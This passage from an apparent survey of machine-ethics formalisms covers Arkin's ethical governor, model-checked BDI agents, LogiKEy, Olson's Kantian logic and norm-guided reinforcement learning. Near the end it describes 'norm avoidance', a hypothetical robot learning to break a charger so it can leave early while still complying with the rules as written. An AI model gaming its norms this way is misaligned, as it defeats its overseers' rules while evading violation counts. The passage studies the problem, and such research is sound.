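For example, the agent generalises from "honest when talking with Jack" and "honest when talking with Jill" to "honest when talking with anybody". In a small simulation, the agent watched an exemplar in a market correctly describe one item as new and another as old. When somebody asked about a third item, the agent described it correctly too. The prover took 3.6 seconds.

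The learned trait is a qualified form of honesty, since the printed condition requires both that the agent believes the statement and that making it has positive utility. An agent with this trait has no reason to lie, but it may keep quiet about a defect if telling the buyer would do more harm than good.

Admiration is also unreliable. An agent counts as virtuous if enough others treat it as an exemplar, so a popular swindler could qualify if his admirers misjudge what he does. If prevented deaths count as benefits, an observer could admire the person who pushes P₃, although the push violates the doctrine of double effect. An earlier version by Govindarajulu and colleagues avoided this by requiring that an admirable action have no bad effects, but under that rule nobody could admire the person who switches the trolley either.

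### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an ethical governor for military robots, a separate component between the system that proposes an attack and the weapon. It stores constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement as obligations and prohibitions. The robot may fire only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition applies. The governor then looks for a way of attacking that limits harm to civilians and their property.

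Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulated missions. Such demonstrations can show that the rules block an attack on a site once the robot has identified it as protected, but they do not measure how often a robot would identify protected sites correctly in a war.

The governor's default is to do nothing, which makes sense for a weapon but not for a courier with a deadline.

### Verified ethical agents

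Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues aim to prove properties of an agent's choices before deployment. They build on belief-desire-intention agents, whose decisions come from an explicit program. In one line of their work, the program contains a ranking of ethical principles, and when every available plan violates at least one principle, the agent picks the plan with the least serious violations.

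In another project, Dennis and colleagues started from a "consequence engine", a component that simulates the results of each possible action and selects the most ethical one. According to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), they created a language for specifying such engines as agents, rebuilt an existing case study in it, and verified the engine's operation with a model checker called AJPF.

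A model checker explores every way a program can run, given a model of its surroundings, and either proves that a stated property holds or finds a run that violates it. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the model checker AJPF checks the same code that the agent will later run, and does so in advance, so it does not slow the agent down.

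The properties can refer to beliefs, for instance that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. A property about beliefs can hold even when the agent breaches its contract. "The courier never enters corridor C while it believes the time is between minute 10 and minute 20" could be true of the robot with the fast clock, which breached clause 2.

### Deontic logics in a proof assistant

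LogiKEy, a framework that Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre published in 2020, lets researchers test the norms themselves before building them into an agent. They can try different deontic logics on the same rules without writing a new theorem prover for each logic.

The method translates each logic into higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as objects. A statement becomes a function that returns true or false for each possible world. Standard deontic logic's Op ("p is obligatory") is translated as "p returns true for every acceptable world". Isabelle, an existing proof assistant, can work with these definitions directly.

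Its tools search for a proof and for a small model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A prover could derive the contradiction from the first encoding of Chisholm's puzzle. For a better encoding, the model finder could show that the sentences are consistent by producing a model in which they are all true. DCEC has no such check because its operators get their meaning from rules of inference, not models.

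LogiKEy's results are proofs and models of this kind. A designer can use them to check whether a set of norms is consistent and what follows from it, but not to predict how a robot will behave in a corridor.

### Judging an act together with its purpose

All these systems need somebody to write down the moral rules. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to derive them from Immanuel Kant's single principle that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose", which Olson writes as For(φ₁, φ₂), where φ₁ is the action and φ₂ the purpose. Olson applies "permissible" and "obligatory" to the whole maxim, so cutting somebody with a knife can be impermissible for a murderer and permissible for a surgeon.

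To test a maxim, the agent supposes that it acts on the maxim in a world where everybody with the same purpose does likewise. If this leads to a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible. In the first example, Karli wants to get money for a trip by falsely promising to repay Jan:

1. In the imagined world, everybody who wants travel money makes a false promise to get it.
2. At least one other person wants travel money, so somebody makes a false promise.
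3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes Karli.
4. A promise that nobody believes does not produce any money.
5. By acting on her maxim, Karli is committed to the view that her promise does produce money.

The last two lines contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. The proof about helping works differently, because Karli would not be alive to want anything in a world without help. It yields a looser duty to help some people sometimes.

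These proofs depend on the chosen background facts. If Karli's background includes nobody else who wants travel money, step 2 fails and so does the proof. The logic permits any maxim that does not lead to a contradiction, so it permits more to an agent that knows fewer facts. Under the background facts, a single false promise anywhere also destroys all belief in promises. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most".

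A more serious problem comes from the rule that if φ → ψ holds, anybody who wills φ also wills ψ. The published proofs apply this rule to background facts. Let m stand for "Karli has travel money", and suppose the background contains ¬m and Karli plans to earn the money by working. Since m is false, m → ¬m is true. Karli wills m, so by the rule she also wills ¬m. Another rule forbids willing both, so her honest plan is impermissible too. Adding times to the formulae would avoid this, because having no money today does not contradict having some next month.

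The definition of obligation is also odd. "It is obligatory to do φ₁ for φ₂" means "it is impermissible to omit φ₁ for φ₂". From the proof about leisure, Olson concludes that Karli must help some people. But under the derived formula, she must help them in order to have leisure time, which is hardly what Kant meant.

### Norms for agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and gradually learns from numerical rewards which ones to prefer, rather than reasoning from clauses. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis by Benoît Alcaraz, describes several ways of combining this kind of learning with explicit norms.

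In Emery Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning, the environment labels each state the agent visits. Rules applied to these labels determine whether the agent has violated a norm, and the agent learns to put compliance ahead of its task reward. In AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, judging agents assess the learner's behaviour against moral values. The framework turns each judgement into a number and combines it with the task reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh a bad judgement.

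Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, adds a panel of advisers representing stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the law. The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For instance, "a passenger is having a heart attack" might defeat the ban on speeding, and "an ambulance has already arrived" might defeat that argument and restore the ban. The learner then trains under the resulting norms.

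Writing these arguments by hand is slow, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data. He tests the agents in simulated taxi environments, tracking their rewards and violations during training, and compares the algorithm's accuracy with that of a standard classifier. These tests measure behaviour, which the trolley simulations and the Kantian proofs do not. However, a low number of violations in simulation does not prove that an agent will always comply, and Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work.

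The thesis also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits its norms without breaking them. Suppose the hospital adds an exception that lets the battery fall below 20% if the charger is broken. A robot that earns more by leaving early could learn to break the charger. It would still comply with clause 3 as written, so counting violations would not detect the problem. Alcaraz warns that norm avoidance affects other kinds of normative agent too. A planner that only minimises breaches could find the same loophole without any learning.

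### Is this moral reasoning?

Critics often object that an agent that follows encoded rules is not reasoning morally. Olson argues that rules about actions alone give machines only a weak sense of morality. Such an agent cannot distinguish a company that cuts pollution out of duty from one that does so for publicity. It also depends on people to foresee every exception, and it cannot question its own rules.

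The trolley agent is open to much of this criticism. It considers intentions, but the designer supplies its duty, its utilities and the doctrine itself, and it cannot assess whether the doctrine is right. Olson's logic reduces this dependence without removing it. If somebody describes Karli's murder as destroying a collection of cells, the logic may permit it, and Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement. Learning does not solve this problem either. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) describes combining sophisticated ethical theories with adaptive learning in a single architecture as an open challenge.

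The objection matters less for a contract, though. The hospital needs its medicine on time and its patients undisturbed, and a robot with no moral understanding can provide both. The objection is stronger in cases that nobody foresaw, like the carbon monoxide leak, where following the clauses would have been disastrous.

The main defence of encoded rules is that people can inspect them. When the trolley agent refuses to push P₃, an observer can identify the condition that failed and the formulae responsible. A close reader can also find and remove the misplaced negation, whereas the same mistake in a trained network might show up only as strange behaviour in certain situations. But people can still miss mistakes in rules they are able to inspect, and the extra negation remains in the paper even though its acknowledgements mention five anonymous referees.

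Inspection also covers only what someone has written down. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that certifying that an agent meets an incomplete specification can create an unjustified expectation of safety. It adds that whoever writes the specification decides which behaviour is allowed. In the hospital, that could be the pharmacy, which wants deliveries on time, or the ward, which wants its patients left asleep. Neither the doctrine of double effect nor a model checker can decide between them, but the ward can at least read written rules and object to them.
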